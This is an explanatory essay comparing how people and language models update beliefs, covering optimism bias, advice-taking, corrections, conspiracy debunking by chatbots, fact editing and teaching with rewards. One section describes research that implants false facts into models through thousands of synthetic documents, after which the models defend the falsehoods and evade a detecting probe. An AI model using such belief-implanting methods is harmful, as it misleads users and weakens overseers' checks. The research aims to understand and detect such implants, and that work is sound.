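Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan reported in 2011 that people learn more from good news than from bad. Volunteers estimated their own chances of suffering various misfortunes, saw the average risk for people like them, and later estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. This would help explain how people stay optimistic even when they know the facts.

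Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the pattern was a statistical artefact. One problem is that a person's own risk can reasonably differ from the average. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of an illness is 40%, and that hers is only 20% because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 30%. This is higher than her own estimate, so the experiment counts it as bad news, but it is lower than the average she had in mind. Her family history took the odds from 2/3 down to 1/4, a factor of 3/8. Applying the same factor to the new average gives

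(3/7) × (3/8) = 9/56

or about 14%. She should lower her estimate, and if she does, she will look like someone who refuses to accept bad news.

Even when the experiment labels the news correctly, equal surprises shouldn't always change people's estimates by the same number of percentage points. For example, suppose two people each have personal odds that are half the average odds. One thought the average was 40%, the other thought it was 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. The first should lower their personal estimate by 7.4 points, and the second should raise theirs by 6.5. Together they look slightly optimistic because the downward revision is larger, even though neither is biased.

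Shah and colleagues found no optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remained after they controlled for these problems, and that people were more optimistic than a Bayesian with the same priors would be. In 2022, Burton and colleagues ran the standard procedure with neutral events, which people have no reason to be hopeful about, and still found seemingly biased updating. Their results also varied with the method of analysis.

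The neutral events are the most damaging evidence because they show that the procedure can produce an asymmetry without any optimism, but they don't rule out that hope sometimes affects belief. Other experiments gave people signals of known accuracy about their own intelligence or looks, so that Bayes' rule would give an exact answer, and the results were mixed. The bias may exist in some settings, but popular accounts often overstate how well established it is.

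### Probabilities inside a pretrained model

One reason to expect language models to follow Bayes' rule, at least roughly, is that pretraining rewards them for predicting the next word well. The best way to do that is to weigh each kind of text the model could be reading by how well it fits the words so far.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models that had only been pretrained revise probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. In one item, a text about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the next words might be "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen". The evidence is a sentence about preferring to read social observers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each name without the evidence, to the evidence after each name, and to each name after the evidence. Bayes' theorem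 relates these probabilities, so the researchers could check whether they were consistent with each other without needing a correct answer for comparison.

Across 6,460 such comparisons, every model changed its probabilities too little on average. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the slope of the actual change in log odds against the correct change was 0.46. If, by that model's own numbers, the evidence favoured Austen by 4 to 1, its odds on Austen would typically rise by a factor of 1.9 instead of 4. A probability of 50% would rise to 65% instead of 80%.

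Larger models were more coherent, meaning that their changes correlated better with the correct ones. The correlation was 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion weights and 0.74 for the one with 8 billion. However, a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation, so the slope matters too. The slope usually rose with size, but it was still below 0.5 in the largest model, which had almost 15 billion weights.

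The low slopes resemble human conservatism but may have a different cause. Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes were low. They were lower when the evidence sentence was itself improbable, which suggests that the choice of sentences contributed. Random error in the likelihood ratios would also flatten the slope. In addition, the model predicts what a writer who likes social observers would write next, rather than judging whether a claim is true.

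A post-trained assistant can state a probability when asked. Cheng and colleagues showed models the evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and smaller models' answers correlated less. The Bayesian answer depended on another model's ratings of the evidence (Gemini 2.5 Pro), although human raters largely agreed with those ratings. Large models could also approximate a biased rule when told to follow one, such as Grether's formula with particular exponents. How conservative such a model looks therefore depends partly on its instructions.

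### People and models on the same problem

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that 294 people had answered in an earlier study. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The participant estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, learns that one of them, say the woman, recently performed surgery, and then estimates the probability again. Participants also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could work out what revised probability each set of answers implied.

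People and models both gave answers close to those implied by their own estimates, but the models were more rigid. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That estimate makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so performing surgery would prove that someone is not a nurse.

The order of the questions mattered more for the models than for people. When Claude gave its estimates about surgery first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it gave them last, the median was 95%. This is probably because a zero already in the conversation becomes part of the input for the next answer. People share this weakness, though they don't have their earlier answers in front of them word for word.

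### Advice and earlier answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people who receive advice usually give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, perhaps because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, gave models advice with a stated accuracy, so Bayes' rule determines the right response. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Gemma first chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then gave it the answer and stated accuracy of another model, which was fictitious. This prompt either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

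Suppose Gemma is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × (3/7), or 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. Gemma should therefore lose some confidence but keep its answer. In general it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, it switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
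|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row shows the response to worthless advice, since an adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options is guessing. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. The flattery that models can learn from training on human ratings doesn't seem to explain this difference, because a model that simply deferred to others should overrate agreement as well.

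When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched in only 39% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. If the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never switched, and its confidence went up even though it had learned nothing new. In a simpler task about even numbers, the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it was shown.

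The effect depended on who the prompt said had given the answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer 33% of the time, about as often as when the prompt showed no answer (31%).

Of the biases in these experiments, Gemma's bias towards its own answer seems the most likely to have a true human counterpart. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards the choice they had made. For both people and Gemma, the bias also seems to depend on the answer being their own. The causes could still differ, since people may want to avoid regret or appear consistent, and nothing in the experiment shows that Gemma has such a motive. Gemma's excessive response to disagreement is closer to the opposite of how people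 respond to advice.

### Worsening and improving patients

Language models can also show an asymmetry that at first looks like the reverse of the good-news effect. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They then held this earlier estimate fixed and altered the recorded breathing measurements to be worse or better.

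| Size of the alteration | Rise in estimate after worsening | Fall in estimate after improvement | Difference after correcting for room to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 0.16 |

The last column adjusts for a problem of scale like the one in the human experiments. An estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this adjustment, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle, and more to worsening when the evidence was moderate or strong.

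The experiment doesn't show how large either change should have been. Two alterations of the same size need not be equally informative, since a sharp drop in oxygen may predict the next day better than a sharp recovery does. So the model may be biased towards bad news, or bad news may deserve more weight here. Either way, the result has little to do with the claim about humans, which concerns people's hopes for themselves, because the model was estimating a stranger's risk.

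It also forecast poorly. Given a case that led to ventilation and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Showing a language model its own earlier estimate made its later estimates slightly worse. When the prompt included the previous estimate, the error grew in 46% of later assessments and shrank in 30%. To isolate the cause, Zeng and Zhang made up the earlier estimate and kept the patient's current data the same. Raising the made-up estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. A Bayesian would give weight to an earlier estimate only if it contained separate information, and this one contained none. Average error rose in all eight models they tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion weights. Instructing the models to look at the evidence first did not solve the problem.

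### What the experiments measured

Pretrained models moved too little and Gemma moved too far, but the studies measured movement differently. Imran and colleagues used the probabilities of whole phrases, while Zeng and Zhang used numbers that the model wrote as its answer. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's choices and also took its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Because these probabilities were too extreme, they divided the underlying scores by 3.3 to bring confidence into line with accuracy, which turns a raw 99% into about 80%. They applied the same correction after the advice, so part of the factor of 2.58 could come from the measurement, although the switching itself could not.

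The measures can disagree even within one model, because a model can follow Bayes' rule when it estimates a probability but penalise a person who gives the same answer. Vitali and Banaji also asked GPT-4o and Claude to judge a person who had given the same statistically sound answer about the doctor and the nurse as the models had. Both models condemned that person more strongly than people do.

The models also differed in training. Imran and colleagues tested models without any post-training, while Gemma had been trained to respond to users. For Gemma, a user's message that another system disagrees may work partly as a hint to reconsider. Nobody has run both tests on the same model before and after post-training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from post-training.

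All of these changes are in-context learning, so a new conversation would start from the old probabilities. Changing a factual belief permanently is a separate problem. Because nothing carries over between conversations, Kumaran and colleagues could record Gemma's confidence in its first answer and then ask the question again with no trace of that answer in the input. A volunteer usually remembers the answer they just gave, so experiments on people can't easily separate the effect of new advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer.

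Conservatism is the bias that researchers could easily test better. They could give one model the card task, with signals from 51% to 95%, and record its stated probability, its token probabilities and its choice of deck. If the model overrated the weak signals and underrated the strong ones, that would be good evidence that it shares a pattern with people. If it moved its probability half as far as it should at every signal strength, it would resemble people only in the bag task.

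## Correcting a false belief by argument and by retraining

Someone who accepts a correction today may return to the old belief next week, or may keep relying on it when answering related questions. A good correction therefore has to last and to spread to the beliefs that depend on the corrected one. Researchers have tested both in people and in language models, although there was at first some doubt about whether corrections work on people at all.

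### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it contradicted. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that investigators had found some. In the delta rule, this backfire effect would correspond to a negative learning rate.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested whether correcting a false belief can strengthen it. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose the kinds of polarised issue where backfire was most likely, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016) described an earlier version of the work,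 with 36 issues, in which a correction about Iraq did backfire. The effect disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply.

Other teams have also mostly failed to replicate the effect, and the positive results come from subgroups that differ from study to study. There may be rare exceptions, but corrections don't generally make people believe the opposite.

### Continued influence

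People can accept a correction and still keep some of the old belief. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When the researchers asked why there was so much smoke, many people still mentioned the paint, even though they could recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the messages gave another cause, such as arson, probably because a retraction alone leaves the fire unexplained.

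Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction depend on the measure. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies of science misinformation and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that Chan and Albarracín's measure compares the effect of the correction with the influence the misinformation still has. Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate its truth at 30 out of 100, people who saw it rate it at 70, and people who also saw a correction rate it at 50. The correction removed 20 points and left 20, so the measured debunking effect is zero. An average near zero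 can therefore mean that corrections removed about half of the misinformation's influence, which most people would call a partial success.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test. Many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy needs such as certainty or control. If so, facts should make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier counterarguments had been too general to address each believer's own evidence.

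Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the treatment group, the model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average. It had the participant's reasons and rating, and was instructed to persuade them. The control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI and rated the statement again afterwards.

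In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27% of the treatment group dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. In relative terms, belief in the treatment groups fell by about 20%.

The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect would still be 12.7 points.

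The correction lasted, but it had little effect on other beliefs. Belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories, most of which the participant had not discussed, fell by about 3 points on average. Participants may have been reasoning correctly, because a better understanding of the 2020 election implies nothing about the moon landing. The warehouse fire is a better test of whether a correction spreads, because the belief that burning paint caused the thick smoke depends on the belief that there was paint.

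In 2026 *Science* issued a formal warning about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the accompanying summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The results given above in points predate the correction. The errors seem to affect the exact figures more than the conclusion, especially since other researchers have found the effect. Nyhan, who helped discover the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

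The original team and its collaborators have also tested variations of the procedure. The abstract of *Just the facts* reports that the effect persisted under most changes to the dialogue in an experiment with 1,297 people. The effect also held in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, so it doesn't seem to depend on people knowing that an AI is making the argument.

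Newer theories were harder to shift. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 people soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points, five to seven times as much as a fact sheet did. After a second attempt on Trump's life, the odds of expecting a cover-up were about half as high among people who had talked to the chatbot about the first. The equivalent follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

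These results show that argument can modestly change beliefs that many people thought were immune to it. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, summarised in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, suggests that such changes spread little to other beliefs, since arguments worked better on the specific beliefs they addressed. Arguments were also more persuasive when they offered another explanation of the events, as in the warehouse experiment.

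### Three ways to correct a model

The simplest way to correct a language model is to state the new fact in the conversation. This is in-context learning, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation.

Fact editing changes the weights directly. In one common approach, engineers treat a layer of the network as a store in which a pattern of activity k, produced by a subject such as "France", retrieves a pattern v, which leads to an answer such as "Paris". The layer's weights W turn k into Wk. To make the subject retrieve a new pattern v*, the simplest edit is

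W ← W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The first bracket is the wanted output minus the current output, so the edit resembles the delta rule with a learning rate of 1. As in the plant experiment, the change affects other inputs more when they overlap more with the edited one. If k is (1, 0), a different phrase for the same subject that produces (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, and a related question that produces (0, 1) gets none. Modern methods such as AlphaEdit also restrict the edit to disturb other stored facts as little as possible.

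A third method trains the model further on many documents that treat the new fact as true. This takes more compute, but the gradient steps can change the model's predictions in many different contexts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared the three methods, mainly on Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from a golfer's invented refusal to join a new tour to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the training method, another model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, totaling about 20 million tokens. The documents described a world in which the fact was true, including the fact's background and some of its consequences.

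To test whether a fact had spread, the researchers set tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted models and the models trained on documents usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, except for the most absurd claims. Edited models did poorly. An edit often established only one part of the story, and making more edits per claim didn't consistently help. The comparison puts editing at a disadvantage, because it was designed for single facts, such as a country's capital, and these facts were small narratives.

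### How well trained-in facts resist challenge

Slocum and colleagues then told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had a second model argue against that fact over four turns.

Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the training documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than about one in ten answers switched positions partway through the reasoning, in either direction. A model told only to pretend the fact was true also did badly when asked to examine its own reasoning, so the trained models were probably doing more than pretending.

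The debate resembles the conspiracy experiment with a model in place of the believer, and the model was harder to persuade. The scores aren't comparable, though, because participants rated their own confidence while a judge classified the model's answers. The result also looks different from the experiments in which Gemma changed its answers too readily when an adviser disagreed. This is probably because Gemma had little to support its choice between two latitudes, while these models had trained on thousands of consistent documents about a single claim.

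How well training implanted a false fact depended heavily on its plausibility, and the probability the original model assigned to the fact was a good predictor. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's original training data ended.

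The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect. It made no clear difference whether they attributed their claims to real institutions, invented ones or no one, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. The variety of the documents mattered more. Given the same number of documents, a model trained on paraphrases of one text could state the fact as well as one trained on diverse documents, but it applied it less often to indirect questions.

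All of these experiments replaced a truth with a falsehood. Correcting a real error should generally be easier, since the rest of the model's knowledge is more likely to support the new fact. But the basic version of the training also made models bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, which would matter in a finished product. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each training document with a special tag reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it.

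The models also usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to adopt the false facts. That is one to five million tokens, or roughly 750,000 to 3.75 million words, while a person can learn from one sentence that a shop has moved.

### The reversal curse

An earlier discovery helps explain the benefit of varied documents. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could complete the sentence from the name, but when asked who directed the film, they were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the time when given the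 parent's name and asked for the famous child.

This happens because a gradient step on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the film after her name, but the sentence contains no error signal for the probability of her name after the film. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, but the training step doesn't apply it. People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards, but someone who has just learned who directed a film can usually name the director when asked about the film.

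Later work showed that the curse depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learned to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama, which learned only to predict what comes next, answered none correctly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping the words within each name in their usual order, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The problem arises even with trillions of training tokens, since most facts appear rarely on the web and may appear in only one order.

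### The same facts in context and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash facts in its input with training it further on the same facts. With Berglund's celebrities in its input, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. After training on them, it got almost none right, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It always chose names that had appeared as answers during training, regardless of the question.

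A second set of tests used invented words, so the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. For example, it learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to work out that all troff are yomp. The model again made much better inferences when the facts were in its input than when it was trained on them. The advantage was smaller, but still noticeable, for reversed comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

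Training did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote short articles about them. The trained model now answered reversed questions better than chance, possibly because related facts gave it another route to the answer. For instance, learning that eagles have wings may help it connect eagles with birds. But when the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods worked poorly for inferring what followed from that fact.

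The researchers combined the advantages of both by having a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, including the reversals, and then adding these inferences to the training text. Training on the enlarged text often produced better results than giving the model the original facts in context. The added text only stated conclusions that the original facts already implied. A person who thinks through the consequences of surprising news may be doing something similar.

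This also limits what the success of synthetic documents shows. Slocum and colleagues' documents already spelled out some consequences of each false fact, so part of the apparent spread may be closer to recall than to inference. The experiments therefore don't conflict. A model can reason flexibly from facts in its context, but those facts are easy to dislodge. Facts in its weights last longer, and they spread best when the training text spells out the connections.

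### If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome

Suppose a person and a language model both learn that engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart last month and rebuilt it in Rome. The tower's height, builder and construction date stay the same, but their answers about directions, the view from the top and the landmarks of both cities should change.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and some of its descriptions of the tower's surroundings changed too. Roi Cohen and colleagues ran a wider test in 2023 and found that edits often failed to reach related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Nobody seems to have asked the same questions of people and of models corrected in all three ways, so most of this table is inferred from the experiments.

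| Question | Right answer | Person | Model told in the conversation | Model with an edited fact | Model trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| What can visitors see from the top? | Rome | Rome, perhaps after a moment's thought | Rome | Rome or Paris | Usually Rome |
| Which landmarks are in Rome? | The list now includes the tower | Usually includes it | Usually includes it | Often omits it | Includes it if the documents made the link in that direction |
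| What stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris? | No longer the tower | Sometimes still the tower | Usually not the tower | Often still the tower | Depends on whether the documents mention the empty site |
| Where was the tower in 1900? | Paris | Paris | Paris | Possibly Rome | Paris, if the documents describe the move |

Editing is particularly at risk of failing on the last row, because a simple edit replaces one location with another and cannot record a date. The person's most likely mistake is continued influence, such as directing a tourist to the old site out of habit. Explaining why the tower moved should help, as providing a new cause did in the warehouse experiment.

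A month later, the person will probably still remember that the tower moved. The model that was told in conversation will answer "Paris" in a new conversation, while the edited and retrained models should keep answering "Rome" unless later training overwrites the change. If a user insists that the tower never left Paris, the model that has information about the move only in its input is the most likely to switch its answer to "Paris".

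A claim that the tower recently moved to Rome is also easier to train into a model, because it is consistent with older text that places the tower in Paris. If the claim were that the tower had always stood in Rome, it would contradict the model's earlier training text about the 1889 World's Fair. The model would then probably end up like the one with the false law of gravity, giving the new answer to some questions and identifying it as false in others.

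## Praise and punishment as reward or as message

A correction such as "the tower is now in Rome" contains the right answer, but praise and punishment don't. Suppose two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him sweets. He could conclude that the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that using it is the right thing to do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish two ways of learning from praise. A learner can treat praise as a reward to maximize, or as a message about which action is correct.

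Alex will go back to the toilet whichever conclusion he has drawn, so a single action can't show which one it was. The difference shows up in tasks with several steps.

### The dog that never goes indoors

Suppose a woman wants her dog to follow a garden path to the house. She gives it −1 (a scolding) when it steps off the path, +2 (a treat) when it steps back on, and +3 when it enters the house, which ends the walk. The dog is now at the door. If it maximises reward with a discount factor of 0.9, going straight in is worth 3. Stepping off the path, stepping back on and then going in is worth

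−1 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.9² × 3) = 3.23

The detour is the better choice. When the dog is back at the door, it faces the same choice, so it steps off and on forever. Repeating this is worth about 4.2 in total, so the dog will go in only if the woman offers more than that for entering the house or scolds it harshly enough to cancel out the treat. Computer scientists call a loop that gives a net reward a positive reward cycle.

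A dog that takes her feedback as a message would apply something like Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with even odds that she wants it on the path, and assumes that nine in ten of her reactions are correct. The scolding and the treat each multiply the odds in favour of the path by 9, which brings them to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Another lap would only confirm what the dog already believes, so it stays on the path and walks to the door.

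### Training a virtual dog

A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should therefore avoid creating positive reward cycles, while a teacher who is sending messages need not. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used this difference to test which kind of learner people assume when they teach.

Thirty-nine people trained cartoon dogs on a three-by-three grid. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were a garden that the dogs had to avoid. Each participant saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

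In the six moves of the crucial lap, the dog takes three correct steps along the path, turns into the garden, takes another step there, and returns to the start. A teacher who gave +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one would give the dog a total of +2 per lap. Participants gave +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total. They also seemed to know that a dog would enjoy this, since 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

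Only some participants marked each move as right or wrong. About as many rewarded any step onto a path square, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Neither model predicted this, and it creates an even easier cycle, because the dog can collect rewards by walking back and forth.

One objection is that scolding and praise are already forms of communication, so the scale might have encouraged people to send messages. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one, in an experiment for their 2019 article. In the physical group 36 people created a cycle, and in the verbal group 35 did.

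Another objection is that real teachers cut back on treats as the learner improves. Ho and colleagues tested this in the 2015 study by asking 37 people to train a dog whose behaviour got better over several days, whatever feedback it received. When the dog walked the six-move lap after two perfect days, participants still gave it +0.67 on average. In a longer version from 2019, with seven perfect days, the average was +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People do cut back on rewards as the dog improves, which weakens the evidence from isolated moves. But they did so slowly, and were still rewarding individual correct steps at the end.

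In the last set of experiments, also from 2019, the learners responded to the feedback. Each of 540 people trained one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and the other two used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. One of the Bayesian algorithms started by treating all 2,592 possible behaviours on the grid as equally likely. In one version of the experiment, the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

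People taught every algorithm to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach only the Bayesian learners to finish the task. The reward maximisers went back for more praise, and the teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. The algorithms that planned ahead, and so were best at maximising reward, were harder to train than those that learned by habit. A simulated teacher succeeded with all six algorithms by rewarding only arrival at the goal and punishing stepping into the garden or walking backwards.

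This is good evidence about how people teach, at least in a small game over ten short "days", but only indirect evidence about how learners respond, because no real dog or child took part. Ho and colleagues infer that dogs and children probably interpret feedback as communication, since people manage to train them. That seems reasonable, but a treat is also pleasant in itself, and a real learner may respond to both the pleasure and the message. The two can't be fully separate, because if praise weren't pleasant and scolding unpleasant, it would be hard to explain why everyone uses praise to mean "right" rather than "wrong".

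### When the praise stops

The two readings also differ in what happens after the teacher leaves. A reward maximiser that acted only for praise has no reason to repeat the action once the praise stops. If the action had a value of 1, the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 reduces that value to 0.8 after one unpraised attempt and to about 0.11 after ten.

A learner that treats feedback as a message learns from silence only if the chance of silence depends on whether the action was correct. When the teacher is out of the room, silence is certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the learner's belief stays the same. But if she is watching and praises 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, one silence divides the odds that the action was correct by 9.

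Children often keep up behaviour that no longer earns a reward. *Social is special*, a 2017 paper by Ho and colleagues, describes an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. In another experiment, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away some of their winnings, and two weeks later they still did as they had learned.

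Neither result proves that the children were reading messages. Rewarded children may have tasted the vegetable more often and come to like it, and then the taste would be a new reward. The stickers are also awkward for a simple division between incentives and messages, because they had a lasting effect too. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a learner whose only reason for acting was the next sticker. (Some rewards have the opposite effect and reduce interest in an activity.)

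### Reading a punishment

People also seem to expect punishment to work as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, found that people expected a punishment with a clear message but no cost to the offender to be as effective as a costly one. In some situations they preferred the harmless punishment. They also expected offenders to learn more when the punishment's point was easier to work out. These are beliefs about what works, so they don't show that harmless punishment changes behaviour as much as costly punishment does.

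Older research on praise measured how learners interpret it. If a pupil thinks the teacher doesn't know how able she is, she takes praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. If she thinks the teacher does know, the effect can reverse. Warm praise for an easy sum suggests the teacher expected her to fail, and criticism suggests he thought she could do better. Ho and colleagues cite this as evidence that people interpret feedback by reasoning about the teacher's mind. A learner that only added up pleasant and unpleasant experiences would have no reason to reverse its response.

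People can also misread or reject a message. In the experiments in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, people read about authorities punishing someone in an imaginary society. Their conclusions about the act and the authority's motives depended on their prior beliefs about both. For example, someone who already thinks a headteacher is biased may learn more from a punishment about the headteacher than about the rule.

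### From reward to judgement: TAMER and COACH

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they first let people train machines. The obvious design was to feed the trainer's approval into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as reward, like points in a video game. *Social is special* explains why the results were poor. Trainers created positive reward cycles, so they could successfully train only agents that ignored future rewards. Trainers also stopped giving feedback once the agent had learned its task, as Charles Isbell and colleagues found in 2001 with Cobot, a program that took part in an online chat world. Satisfied users fell silent, but the algorithm treated their silence as a loss of reward and unlearned the behaviour.

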